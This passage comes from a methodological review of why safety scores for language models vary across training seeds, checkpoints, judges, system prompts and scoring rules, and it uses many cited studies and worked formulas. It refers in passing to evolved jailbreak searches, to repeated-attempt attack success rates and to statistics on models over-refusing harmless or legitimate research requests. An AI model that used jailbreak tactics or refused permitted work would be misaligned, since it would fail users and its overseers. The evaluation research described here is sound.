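Training more models reduces the error, and repeating pretraining reduces it more than repeating safety training alone. With three pretraining runs, each followed by one round of safety training, the standard error falls to 3.44/√3, or 1.99 points. With one pretraining run and three rounds of safety training, the variance shares imply that it would fall only to about 3.0 points, because all three models would share the same random variation from pretraining. Even an unlimited number of rounds would leave an error of about 2.7 points.

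Pretraining contributes more of the variation than safety training does, and it also takes far more processor time. One 1B pretraining run took the team about 745 hours, while one round of safety training took about 30. This probably explains why most studies that report results over several seeds repeat only the fine-tuning. If these shares hold elsewhere, the error bars in those studies leave out the largest part of the run effect.

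### Training again from the same seed

Reusing a pretraining seed does little to reproduce a model. Chang and colleagues repeated one 1B run twice with its original seed. The average corrected correlation among the three runs was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for assistants with the same base model. Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between using different seeds and sharing a base model.

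After one training step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of parameters already differed between the runs, by a few millionths of their size. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. By the end of training, the first rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would have been.

The seed controls both the starting weights and the data order, so the team also trained one model that kept only the original weights and another that kept only the original order. Neither made the assistants measurably more alike, since the correlation was 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 when the runs shared neither. On harmless prompts, the three runs from the same seed agreed slightly less than runs from different seeds (0.819 and 0.851), so refusals of harmless requests are no easier to reproduce.

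Post-training is much more repeatable. When the team repeated the safety training of twelve models with the same base and the same seed, the corrected correlation was 0.9999, and refusal rates on the seven prompt sources changed by at most 2.23 points. Starting from the same base model can produce a close copy of an assistant, but using the same seed alone cannot.

### Errors by the judge

The measured non-refusal rates in this experiment are too high, because WildGuard often mistook a refusal for compliance. By its labels, the 150 models failed to refuse 52.8% of adversarial prompts on average. Two of the researchers then labelled 400 answers by hand without knowing WildGuard's labels. They agreed with only about half of its non-refusal labels, although it missed very few actual non-refusals. Correcting for the mislabelled refusals lowered the average to 27.8%.

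Such a large error could have affected the main result. Assistants with the same base model often write nearly identical answers, so a judge that mislabels one will mislabel the other and make the two seem more alike. To test this, the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models, two from each of two base models. The correlation was higher for models with the same base than for models from different runs, by 0.156 using the researchers' labels and by 0.203 using WildGuard's labels for the same answers. The difference is therefore real, but the judge may have exaggerated it. The 95% interval for the human result (0.036 to 0.294) is too wide to tell by how much.

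The judge could also be stricter with some models than with others, which would look like variation between runs. The correction cannot remove that error, because it multiplies every model's rate on a given source by the same factor. As expected, the variance shares barely change with the correction (they were 51%, 31% and 18% before it). The researchers found no sign that the judge's accuracy depended on the pretraining data, but they had only about 16 hand-labelled answers per corpus.

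In the set of 1,200, the two researchers also disagreed 152 times about whether an answer was a refusal or harmless compliance. The same researcher had chosen refusal in 145 of those cases. The difference between the two kinds of pair remained positive with either researcher's labels alone, at 0.144 and 0.124.

### A different last one per cent of pretraining

Some surprising differences between models of the same size have causes other than chance. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) changed a very small part of the training recipe and found an effect that ordinary testing would have missed. They took one checkpoint of the open model OLMo 2 1B, trained on about 49 billion tokens, and continued pretraining six copies of it. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens from a single source, such as general web text, mathematics, or "safety text" made up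 of harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them.

All six branches then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and afterwards they were hard to tell apart. The web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text branch 88.2%. Their scores for following instructions and for general ability were also within about a point of each other.

The next stage was preference optimisation on 60,000 pairs of answers rated for general quality, with no particular focus on safety. It lowered every branch's refusal rate, but by different amounts. The table shows each branch's drop in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three seeds. The first row is a control that was fine-tuned without the extra 500 million tokens.

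| Last 500 million tokens | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |

The 8.2-point gap between web and safety text is a recipe effect, because the researchers chose the text. It is far larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The seeds varied only fine-tuning, preference optimisation and testing, so chance in the extra pretraining could in principle have contributed to the gap. But a second safety-text branch, which went through its corpus only once, lost about as little refusal as the first. The same comparison in a 1B Pythia model also gave a loss of 25.3 points with web text and 10.5 with safety text.

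The position of the safety text in training mattered as well as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The branch with safety text last lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three tests, while the one with safety text first lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7. Teaching the models arithmetic by reinforcement learning also reduced refusal. The web-text and safety-text branches learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers equally well, but the web-text branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text branch lost 6.1.

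The extra refusals were not especially selective, because the safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The main refusal count was the number of answers with one of ten stock phrases near the start. WildGuard's labels matched this count on 97% to 99% of answers, so the counting method is unlikely to explain the gap in refusals.

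A developer who changed the end of pretraining for one size in a family could therefore create a reversal that would appear only after the last stage of post-training. The likelihood of this depends on how large the changed part is relative to the rest of pretraining. The same 500 million tokens protected refusal by 9.1 points when the model had already trained on 49 billion tokens (so the addition was about 1% as many), 3.0 points after 504 billion (too uncertain to distinguish from zero) and 0.5 points after four trillion. But developers who train on trillions of tokens also tend to have longer final stages. Qwen3's last pretraining stage, on long documents, used hundreds of billions of tokens out of 36 trillion, which is also around 1%.

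### New seeds after pretraining

Changing only the fine-tuning seed is the least compute-intensive way to look for differences between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned both Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of about 14,600 harmless instructions, using five seeds. They then measured the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests that each resulting model fulfilled.

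Fine-tuning on these harmless instructions made both models comply with many more unsafe requests whichever seed was used, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another after four passes through the same data. A researcher who had used only one seed could not have known whether the result was at the high or low end of the range.

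Training explains only part of the nine-point spread. Fraser and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, and with 440 prompts this randomness alone could spread the scores of five copies of one model over up to about five points. They also chose this case as the largest of many. But the scores still differed between seeds at temperature zero, where there is no sampling noise, so some of the spread must come from the fine-tuning.

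Chang and colleagues found a similar spread when they reproduced the public post-training of OLMo 2 1B. They ran the preference optimisation four times from the same fine-tuned model, twice with the developer's seed and once with each of two other seeds. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused.

| Prompts | Developer's seed | Same seed again | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
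| StrongREJECT (plain harmful requests) | 91.2 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 89.9 |
| WildJailbreak (mostly disguised harmful requests) | 52.9 | 52.8 | 46.6 | 48.1 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that sound risky) | 37.3 | 36.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

Only the order of the preference examples changed between seeds. This shifted the refusal rate by about three points for plainly harmful requests and by six to eight points for disguised or harmless ones, which fits the idea that training fixes a model's response to blatant requests more firmly than its response to borderline ones. The developer's seed produced the model that refused most often on all three tests. With three seeds that could easily be luck, but someone comparing that model with one of another size would have treated the extra refusals as a property of the 1B size.

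Other experiments found little variation. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that strengthens the link between a model's recognition of harm and its refusals. The researchers retrained their models with three seeds, and the results for all four attacks on the Llama model stayed close together, as did the rates of over-refusal. They ran each competing method with only one seed, so the comparison between methods is less certain than the stability of their own method. Every run also started from the same finished model, so the results don't measure variation from pretraining.

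A small test can make retraining look much more erratic than it is. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of an identical configuration differed by 20 percentage points in refusal rate, a difference of two answers out of ten. They also differed by eight points on a measure of harm. The paper notes that these gaps are about as large as several of the differences it reports between methods, and suggests more prompts and more seeds as the first improvements.

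### Ten runs at each of five sizes

*PolyPythias* retrained base models at a range of sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. Larger models reliably beat smaller ones on the tasks where any of them did better than chance. These tasks tested ordinary abilities, and the base models cannot show how refusals vary.

Individual answers were less stable. *PolyPythias* measures agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled near 0.5. Further training made each model's answers more consistent with its own final answers without increasing agreement between runs.

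In the safety results, averages also vary less than the individual items behind them. The comparison is limited because kappa and a corrected correlation are different measures, and some disagreement in *PolyPythias* comes from questions where the models are guessing.

The project compared each model's final accuracy on four tasks with that of the other nine models of its size, and counted a run as an outlier if it was more than two standard deviations from the average. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, which is reassuring for someone planning a single small experiment. But both were among the ten runs at the largest size, 410M. A developer who had trained only one of those two would have seen a dip at that size that the other eight runs do not support.

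### Neighbouring checkpoints of one run

If safety scores change a lot between neighbouring checkpoints, part of the difference between two sizes could also come from when the developer stopped training each model.

Scores for ordinary abilities vary by a small but not trivial amount. *Signal and Noise* reports that over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1B model, accuracy on a set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 points. The paper also compares 20 more 1B models, ten trained with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks that fluctuated most between late checkpoints also tended to vary most between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer could therefore use one run's checkpoints to identify unreliable tests. It is unknown whether this works for refusals, because all 30 benchmarks in the study measure knowledge,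 mathematics or programming.

Most studies that track safety scores through training look at fine-tuning, and they disagree on the usual trend. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose or stayed elevated as fine-tuning continued. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that harmful compliance usually rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1B to 8B on five harmless datasets and tested every checkpoint on 1,840 unsafe prompts. By the fifth pass, both 8B models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, the 4B model was safer, and the 1B model was less safe.

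The two studies used different judges and mostly different data, so both results could be correct for their own cases. But if the second pattern is common, the comparison between a 1B and an 8B model depends on when the tester stops training. Both models are less safe than before after one or two passes through the data, but only the 1B model is after five.

Some of the largest swings in the second study came from mislabelled replies rather than changes in safety. Two of the datasets required one-word or one-letter answers, and the Qwen models began to answer unsafe prompts the same way. A single-letter reply cannot help anyone do harm, but the judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many such replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge had misclassified a loss of ability as a loss of safety.

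Random variation in a model's answers can also create an apparent trend between checkpoints. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines models that train on their own answers. In a test with ten harmful prompts, refusals appeared to fall by ten points during this training. The researchers then used 50 prompts with four answers each and ran the test three times on the same saved checkpoints. The measured changes in refusal were −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second result was statistically significant by the usual standard, so a team that had run the test only once and got that result might have published it as a decline.

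*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies models that begin to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as Qwen2.5-32B trained on risky financial advice. Bad behaviour increased fairly steadily as the model fitted the training data better, with some fluctuation between checkpoints. The researchers also repeated the training with different learning schedules. The largest difference in score between runs shrank steadily as they increased the number of test answers, so most of the apparent variation between those runs was noise in the test.

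Evidence from inside the models also points to gradual change. *SafeEvo* (2026) traces refusal circuits, the parts of a network that produce refusals, through successive checkpoints of safety training. The circuits changed slowly between checkpoints, and after several steps their similarity to the original circuit had fallen to about 0.60. But the search method could find more than one refusal circuit in the same checkpoint, so some of the measured change may come from the method itself. Behaviour could also change abruptly even when the circuits change gradually, since a small shift could turn a borderline refusal into compliance.

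Two models can swap rank during training even when each changes smoothly. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the safety-text branch refused slightly less than the web-text branch at the start of preference optimisation and clearly more at the end. A developer who had stopped early would have ranked the two models the other way round.

Released checkpoints are not a random sample of late ones either. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist cites Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, according to which the company ran the same safety tests on many checkpoints during training and used the results to guide training. nostalgebraist infers that training continues until the model passes enough of them. If developers choose checkpoints this way, a released model will tend to look better on the developer's own tests than on new ones, partly because a lucky score helps a checkpoint get chosen.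 This advantage would depend on how many checkpoints the developer tested, and that number can differ between model sizes in one family.

### Above one billion parameters

Researchers have measured how a new pretraining run affects refusals only in models of up to 1B parameters. Most of the families with puzzling safety scores extend to 27B, 70B or more. Experiments with new fine-tuning seeds have used much larger models, up to 72B in Canale's work, but they don't repeat pretraining, which mattered more than fine-tuning in the 150-model study.

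Larger models might vary less between training runs, but the evidence is weak. Chang and colleagues tested three sizes and found that runs on the main corpus agreed a little more at 1B (0.814) than at 150M (0.784) or 300M (0.770). But agreement fell from 150M to 300M, and each size had only three runs.

The 1B assistants also have a much higher failure rate than many current ones. They failed to refuse about 28% of adversarial prompts even after correction for the judge's errors, whereas some Qwen3.5 models give unsafe answers to about 1% of the harmful prompts in SSP-Bench. A standard error of 3.44 points would be implausibly large for a rate near 1%, so the figure can't apply unchanged to every model and test. It is more plausible for families such as Gemma 3, whose larger members had rates of about 15%, or for jailbreaks that still succeed fairly often.

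Differences in training add to the uncertainty. All 150 models come from one series of pretraining runs with 100 billion tokens each, a small fraction of what developers now use. None went through reinforcement learning, which could correct the chance effects of earlier stages or add new ones. We can't tell which from these data, because the study used only one post-training procedure and replaced only its safety examples.

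The obvious next step is to repeat the experiment at 7B. According to Chang and colleagues, another team has already pretrained ten 7B models that differ only in their starting weights, using about 15,000 processor hours for each. Safety training would take far fewer, so most of the computation for a larger study has already been done, but *PolyPythias* notes that the checkpoints from those ten runs are not public.

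## Measuring the same model twice

Anyone can retest a released checkpoint, even though few researchers can repeat its pretraining. Any difference between the two scores is measurement error. Part of this error is random and shrinks as the test includes more prompts. The rest comes from the tester's choices, such as the judge, the scoring rule and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). Those choices can bias the comparison between sizes, and adding prompts doesn't remove that bias.

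### Twenty answers to every prompt

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 876 plain harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. These were sampling seeds, which fix the random choice of words in an answer, not training seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

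Most requests drew the same label all 20 times. The share with at least one different label was 18.4% for Gemma 3 and between 26.3% and 27.7% for the other three models. A single odd answer is enough to count as a flip, so this share would grow if each model answered more often. Larsen therefore also calculates a stability score for each prompt,

S = (number of answers with the most common label) / 20,

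and treats a prompt as highly unstable if S is below 0.8, which means that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agree. By this stricter measure, 6.7% of prompts were unstable for Gemma 3, 10.4% for Llama, 11.8% for Qwen3 and 12.0% for Qwen2.5.

Many of the flips were between refusal and partial compliance. Across the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped when refusal, partial compliance and compliance were separate labels, 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal. The subject of the request also mattered. In a closer look at Llama with a different judge, 89.3% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. A benchmark with many copyright prompts will therefore give less repeatable results than one without them.

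As expected, more prompts flipped at a higher temperature. For Llama, the share that flipped across the five seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. Rounding differences in the graphics processors can change the text even at temperature 0. At that setting, Llama gave five identical answers to 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5 to only 17.6%.

The judge caused some of the remaining flips, and its labels were less consistent for Qwen2.5 than for Llama. Among prompts where the model gave five identical answers, the judge gave mixed labels to one of 643 for Llama and nine of 154 for Qwen2.5.

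### When flips cancel out

If a quarter of the prompts can flip, we might expect the total score to jump about from one test to the next. It usually doesn't, because flips towards refusal and flips towards compliance largely cancel. Let pᵢ be the probability that a model fails to refuse prompt i. If a tester repeats the whole test with one answer per prompt, the standard deviation of the non-refusal rate is

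√[p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / n.

A prompt that the model always refuses adds nothing to this sum, and one that it refuses half the time adds 0.25. If 219 of 876 prompts were coin flips and the rest never changed, the standard deviation would be only 0.8 percentage points. Larsen's data is less unstable than this, since most of the prompts that flipped still had a strong majority label. On a test of 100 prompts with 25 coin flips, however, the standard deviation would be 2.5 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

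Flips cancel only if they are independent, so a change that pushes many borderline answers in the same direction moves the total. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5. The two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of about 35,000 answers, but most of their disagreements went one way. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 13.0% of the answers as something other than a refusal, 6.6 points lower than the 19.6% from the first judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

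Cancellation also fails when a test allows several attempts and counts any success. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K,

which rises quickly even for a small p. Take two invented models. The first always complies with 5% of prompts and never with the rest, while the second complies with every prompt 5% of the time. With one attempt per prompt, both have an attack success rate of 5%. With 50 attempts, the first stays at 5% and the second reaches 92%.

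Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that mix the two kinds of rate. In one, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new attack had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had only one. In their own experiment, they sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature and succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model with a similar number of attempts, though with a different judge. Success rates for two model sizes are therefore comparable only if the attacker had the same number of attempts at each, and which size appears safer may still depend on that number.

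### Four generations of Gemma under two scoring rules

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, by Subhadip Mitra, tests one model from each of four generations. For each model, a program evolves jailbreaks by altering and recombining them, and keeps the best one for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. The attack success rate is the share of the kept jailbreaks that succeed. Mitra ran the search three times per model.

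In the first version of the paper, every answer that was not a refusal counted as a success. In the second, from November 2026, the judge must also label the answer harmful. The second version adds how often each model gave harmful answers to the 400 original requests, before any evolution.

| Model | Evolved attacks: not refused | Evolved attacks: harmful answer | Original requests: harmful answer |
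|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 59.4% | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.5% | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.7% | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.9% | 12.3% | 4.6% |

The stricter rule halves Gemma 3's rate and changes some of the gaps between models even more, but it leaves the four models in the same order. Gemma 1 is 13.9 points worse than Gemma 2 under the first rule and 2.3 points worse under the second, a gap well within the variation between searches. In the copyright category, the first rule gives every generation a rate of 100%, while the second gives rates between 16% and 34%.

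The first version claimed statistical significance because a programming error produced p-values of about 0.03. Three searches per model cannot give a p-value below 0.10. The original requests are better evidence for the order, because Gemma 3's lead over Gemma 2 on them is about three times its standard error. The searches are much less repeatable. Three searches against the same Gemma 4 checkpoint found copyright success rates of 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%.

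A larger judge, Llama 3.1 70B, checked 52 of the answers. It agreed with the original 8B judge about refusal on 96.2% of them but only weakly about harm (a kappa of 0.15). That kappa probably understates their agreement. Mitra selected answers with high scores, so the 8B judge had labelled 46 of the 52 harmful, and kappa can easily be low when nearly every answer has the same label. Still, the larger judge rejected 12 of those 46 labels.

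The larger judge confirmed 18 of 21 harmful labels for cybercrime, but only six of nine for misinformation and five of ten for copyright. Gemma 1's successes were mostly in cybercrime and Gemma 4's were mostly in misinformation and copyright, so the original judge may have overstated Gemma 4's rate by a larger proportion than Gemma 1's. The counts are too small to correct for this.

These rates are not evidence about the effect of size, because the four models differ in generation as well as size, which grows from 7B to 31B. Gemma 3 was the first generation that could read images. Any change that Google made between releases could have produced the peak at 12B, even though a plot of the rates against parameter count looks like non-monotonic scaling.

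### Judges that err more on one model

A judge makes two kinds of error. It can miss a harmful answer or wrongly flag a harmless one. If T is the share of harmful answers it catches, F the share of harmless answers it flags and α the true rate of harmful answers, the measured rate will on average be

T × α + F × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe models can get different scores. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but one model scores 46% and the other 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, because the judge must also make each kind of error at the same rate on both models.

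*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that judges' accuracy varies with both the attack and the model being judged. People labelled 6,642 answers from four models, including Gemma 3 1B and 27B. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges averaged less than 60% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. On plain harmful requests, for instance, one judge correctly labelled 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B.

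The title overstates the problem for ordinary tests. The researchers collected only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The result is still a serious warning, since people considered only 1,437 of those 6,642 answers harmful. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

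Style is one likely reason why errors differ between models. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 points. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked judges which of two answers was safer and found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%, while answer length had little effect.

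Style can also differ between sizes. For example, Deniz and colleagues noticed ethical warnings in Gemma 3 27B's harmful answers. If 15% of the model's answers were harmful and such warnings led a judge to miss a further 24% of those, its score would fall by 3.6 points, over three times the gap between the 12B and 27B models on SSP-Bench. If this happened on SSP-Bench, the 27B model would be less safe than its score suggests. But the SSP-Bench judge did catch the examples that Deniz and colleagues describe, so the error may be much smaller.

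The reliability of LLM judges also depends on the subject matter. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges fairly reliable on overt harm such as violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. If two sizes of a model fail on different subjects, their scores will therefore not be equally reliable.

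The instructions given to the judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same answers from six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording alone, without changing structure or role, moved it by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's share moved by only 2.1 points.

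Some models also changed places in the ranking. When the judge's instructions asked for a claim-by-claim assessment, GLM-5 had a harmful rate of 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 5.8%. With one version that asked for an overall verdict, the rates were 15.0% and 16.8%. DeepSeek V3 ranked last with every version. Most of the sensitivity came from copyright requests, whose harmful rate changed by 39.6 points, while the rate for harassment did not change. Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which version is right. The judge was also one of the six models under test. All six come from different developers, but the result applies equally to sizes of one family with similar scores.

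### Small models that do not make sense

Small models often neither refuse a harmful request nor answer it usefully. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 models from 124M to 4B parameters. They used a common scoring scheme that gives 0 for a harmful answer, 1 for a safe one and 0.5 for an ambiguous one. A judge also gives 0.5 for gibberish. The table shows their HarmBench results for three families, leaving out two middle sizes of GPT-2. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

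| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Refused | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 1% | 86% | 13% | 0.56 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 9% | 69% | 22% | 0.56 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 12% | 74% | 14% | 0.51 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 30% | 55% | 14% | 0.42 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 36% | 44% | 20% | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 22% | 30% | 48% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13% | 10% | 77% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12% | 22% | 67% | 0.78 |

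The larger GPT-2 model gives nine times as many harmful answers as the smaller one, but it also refuses more often, and the two changes cancel out in the mean score. In SmolLM2, harmful answers triple from the smallest to the largest model even though refusals become slightly more common, because the larger models give fewer ambiguous answers. A score that counted every answer except a harmful one as safe would rank the 135M model first in its family, mostly because its answers often don't make sense.

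Qwen2.5's mean safety score falls from the 1.5B model to the 3B model, but this reversal depends entirely on how ambiguous answers are scored. If they count as harmful, the share of safe answers is 48% for the smallest model, 77% for 1.5B and 67% for 3B, a larger drop than in the mean score. If they count as safe, the shares are 78%, 87% and 88%, and there is no reversal. Across all the models, changing how ambiguous answers were scored shifted ranks a lot on HarmBench but hardly at all on a set of short, simple prompts that produced few ambiguous answers.

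The share of ambiguous answers correlated only weakly with parameter count (−0.27), too weakly to distinguish from zero with 26 models. It correlated more strongly with whether a model had been trained to follow instructions (−0.49). Judges can also err in the opposite direction. In fine-tuning experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Llama Guard labelled incoherent replies unsafe. A small model that gives incoherent replies can therefore look safer or more dangerous depending on the judge.

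### System prompts, templates and length limits

A tester also has to decide what surrounds each prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. From the refusal rates they calculated two measures. If H is the refusal rate for unsafe requests and F the rate for safe ones, then

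d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

System prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.553 when the prompt encouraged direct answers and 0.302 when it encouraged refusal. Every model had a lower c with the prompt that encouraged refusal. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's averages, the average drop in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

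Changing the system prompt can change how a family's sizes rank, because it affects some models much more than others. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether assistants built for one task refuse unrelated questions. Lengthening the system prompt raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate from 18% to 75%. Mistral 24B started at 89% and changed little, so the longer prompt closed most of the gap between the two models.

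Technical details can have effects of similar size. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable settings. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's recommended chat template, 85% with the default template of a popular software library and 47% with no system message. Storing the parameters in eight bits instead of 16 lowered the rate from 77% to 71%. The default template can change between releases, which can distort comparisons within a family assembled from several releases, such as the Llama series in aiXamine.

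Limits on answer length affect scores too, but in no consistent direction. *SafeChain* (2025) found that unsafe answers from reasoning models tend to be longer than safe ones, so a limit would cut off more unsafe answers than safe ones. *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking* (2025) reports that longer answers made DeepSeek-R1 safer against some attacks, apparently because the model had room to correct itself, but less safe against others, such as requests in code or in other languages.

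*A2D* (2025) varied the limit on response length for a diffusion language model, which fills in words in any order rather than left to right. Shorter limits steadily reduced the attack success rate for the ordinary assistant. But one version with added safety training was more vulnerable at 64 tokens than at 128 or 256. A limit that suits one model size may therefore distort the score of another, especially if the larger model writes more.

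### Scoring rules that reverse the order

Even with perfect labels, a tester has to decide what to count. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design requests. The requests come in sets of three that describe nearly the same task but involve proteins of increasing biological risk, from harmless human proteins to those of tightly regulated pathogens. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%.

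Models that refused often were not necessarily good at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, the refusal rate for the riskiest requests minus the rate for the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, at 94.9% across three equal groups of requests. It must therefore have refused at least about 85% of the harmless ones, so its J can't be higher than about 0.15, yet a test that counted every refusal as safe would have ranked it first.

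A yes-or-no count of refusals also misses answers that help but leave out important parts or add warnings. Half of the 18 leading models often answered the riskiest requests this way. Even the benchmark's riskiest requests describe legitimate research, so refusing them is not clearly right. J measures whether refusals follow the official risk category, not whether they prevent harm.

The results from a separate set of 15 requests that any model should refuse are easier to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused them 96% of the time, and the smaller Flash Lite refused them 45% of the time.

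The clearest case of a metric reversing a trend comes from forecasting. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked language models to predict quantities in simulated games, such as how much money a player would have many turns later. They used two standard scoring rules. The Brier score is

(p − y)²,

where p is the predicted probability of an event and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the same squared error over every possible threshold:

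∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where F(z) is the predicted probability that the quantity is at most z, and y is now its actual value. Lower is better for both.

Suppose the true value is 100 and two forecasters each give 90% probability to exactly 100. One puts the other 10% on 300 and the other puts it on 30,000. Both get a Brier score of 0.01 for predicting whether the value will exceed 200. Their CRPS values are 2 and 299, because CRPS, unlike the Brier score, accounts for how far off the unlikely prediction was.

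At the longest horizon, more capable models did better by the Brier score (a rank correlation of 0.45 with capability) and worse by CRPS (−0.42). The correlations also had opposite signs when Merrill and colleagues calculated both scores from the same forecasts, so the difference did not come from asking different questions. The more capable models extended growth trends too confidently, and their highest predictions were far too high when growth stopped.

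Capability here means a general index of benchmark results, not parameter count. A smaller experiment compared Llama 3.1 at 70B and 405B, and the larger model again had a worse CRPS on series in which growth collapsed. These experiments did not test safety training. But most safety scores resemble the Brier score in one respect, since they count harmful answers without weighing how harmful each one is. If larger models gave harmful answers less often but those answers were more dangerous, a simple count would fall with size while a severity-weighted score could rise.

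### Errors that more prompts do not remove

For two sizes tested in the same way,

measured gap = true gap + (bias for the larger − bias for the smaller) + random error.

Using more prompts or more answers shrinks only the last term. A bias cancels only if it is the same for both sizes. Otherwise it remains, and a longer test makes the biased result look more convincing.

Suppose that a small and a large model both give harmful answers to 15% of prompts. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers from either, but it wrongly flags 6% of the small model's harmless answers and 2% of the large model's, perhaps because the small model writes less clearly. The expected scores are 18.6% and 15.2%, a gap of 3.4 points that comes entirely from the judge's errors. With 100 prompts, the gap is well under one standard error, too small to take seriously. With 1,000 prompts it is two standard errors, and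 with 10,000 it is more than six.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from each size, estimate T and F separately, and calculate

α = (measured rate − F) / (T − F).

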